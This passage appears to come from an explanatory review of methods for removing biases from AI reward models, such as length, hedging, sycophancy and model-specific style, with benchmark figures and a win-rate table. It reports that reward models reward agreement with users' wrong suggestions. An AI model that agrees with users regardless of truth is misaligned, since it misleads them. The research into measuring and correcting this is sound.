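Removing the length direction eliminated DeBERTa's apparent skill at judging verbose solutions, so that skill had come from style. The newer models, which had penalised verbose solutions, became more accurate on them, while their accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed.

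The correction also carried over to other kinds of prompt, though less evenly. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the rank correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length from 0.611 to 0.067, but DeBERTa was right only 26.4% of the time on that benchmark, about as often as guessing. For the AllenAI model, the correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441. That model penalised verbose solutions in mathematics but favoured longer answers in general, and a single direction could not correct both.

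The correction slightly reduced general accuracy, with the average on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa lost the most (2.2 points), followed by the AllenAI model (1.9). Fein and colleagues describe the corrected models as no worse than the originals, but their statistical test counted a loss of up to five points as no worse, and five points is roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

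The correction worked even better on hedging. Hedging the correct answer had reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterward, every model lost less than two points, and two gained slightly. The shift toward hedged answers was also selective. On MMLU questions that Skywork Llama 8B had ranked correctly, it still preferred the plain version of the correct answer 65% of the time, down from 99.7%. On questions it had got wrong, its preference for the plain version fell from 98.6% to 34%. A blanket penalty on hedging had apparently hidden some useful information about which answers were doubtful.

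Removing too much can destroy useful information. When the researchers projected out the directions for low, medium and high confidence labels, the link between the label a model preferred and the model's success rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B. With the removal strength α set to 0.5, the Llama figure stayed at 0.35, so the right strength depends on the model.

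### Sycophancy and model-specific style

The same method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is" and a suggested answer to the user's question, then looked for a direction that separated agreement from disagreement. Removing it often reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but also reduced agreement with correct ones. On BigBench questions that Skywork Qwen 8B could answer alone, its agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. On questions it couldn't answer alone, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. In mathematics, the AllenAI model agreed with wrong suggestions more often after the removal (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and with correct ones far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

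The reward models didn't seem to represent good agreement, where the user is right, separately from bad agreement, where the user is wrong. A simple classifier that read their internal activations scored between 0.49 and 0.77 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the direction picked out both kinds of agreement, projecting it out couldn't remove only the bad kind.

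Fein and colleagues also consider a linear fix unsuitable for model-specific style, the tendency to score text by its resemblance to a particular language model's writing. They argue that this signal is tied to content and varies with the prompt, which is plausible, but their direct evidence is thin. Classifiers could partly detect the style from the activations, with scores of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.62. For length, which they count as a simple bias, the scores after the same step were 0.51 to 0.77. The classifier test doesn't clearly distinguish the two biases, so the case for calling model-specific style complex rests mostly on their argument about content.

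### When the correction brings the bias back

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues tested the projection alongside a length correction that another group had published in 2025. The older method fits a smooth curve f through the scores of many answers plotted against their length, then subtracts it:

r′ = r − f(length).

Its developers had reported that accuracy on RewardBench rose by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models, and that policies trained on the corrected scores had higher length-controlled win rates.

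Lamparth and colleagues applied the correction to the five reward models in the table above. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, and each reward model picked the best. Across all the answers, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the correction worked by that measure. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so the next table gives the average correlation within each prompt. A negative number means a preference for shorter answers. The last two columns show how often the corrected model's pick beat the uncorrected model's under GPT-4-style judging adjusted for length.

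| Reward model | Uncorrected | Curve subtracted | Direction removed | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

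Subtracting the curve left three of the four newer models with a stronger length bias than before, now toward short answers. On mathematics problems, all four models also ended up with a stronger bias, but toward long answers, and the share of the AllenAI model's picks that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one prompt asks for a fact, and its two answers of 50 and 150 tokens both score 1. Another prompt asks for an essay, and its two answers of 450 and 550 tokens both score 3. The reward model has no length preference on either prompt, but across all four answers the best-fitting straight line rises by about 0.0047 points per token. Subtracting that line puts the 150-token answer 0.47 points below the 50-token one, so the correction creates a preference for short answers that the reward model didn't have. The non-linear method of Zhao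 and colleagues may have the same problem, since it measures correlation over batches of answers to different prompts.

Removing the direction worked better here, partly because the researchers had built it from the longest and shortest answers to the same prompt. The AllenAI model's within-prompt correlation ended close to zero, but its picks still lost more often than they won. On the mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, the weakest judge. The four newer models changed by 0.2 points or less.

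### Which biases yield to a simple fix

A fixed correction suits a feature that should be treated about the same way on every prompt. Stock hedges, jargon and vagueness come close, as does verbosity within a narrow task such as school mathematics. Length in general doesn't, because some requests need a long answer. Lamparth and colleagues report that balancing the data and separating length with two outputs each more than doubled the error rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Their own method keeps ODIN's length output but learns from the prompt how much weight to give it. The resulting policy won 37% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%, and its answers were somewhat shorter. This result comes from only one training run, but a correction that depends on the prompt seems a better approach than a more exact curve.

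Lists probably belong with length, since people often want them and the attempt to train reward models against them made the models agree less with people's verdicts. Sycophancy is even harder to correct for, because the reward model has to determine whether the user is right. A judge that works out its own answer first can do this when the answer can be checked, but adjusting the score can't add knowledge that the judge lacks.

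It is mostly unknown how well these fixes hold up in training. Of the 30 attempts that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed, 12 reported better policies and no sign of harm, but none measured enough of the policy's other behavior to rule out that one bias had replaced another. Quality fell in at least one setting in five attempts, including both methods that Lamparth's team retested.
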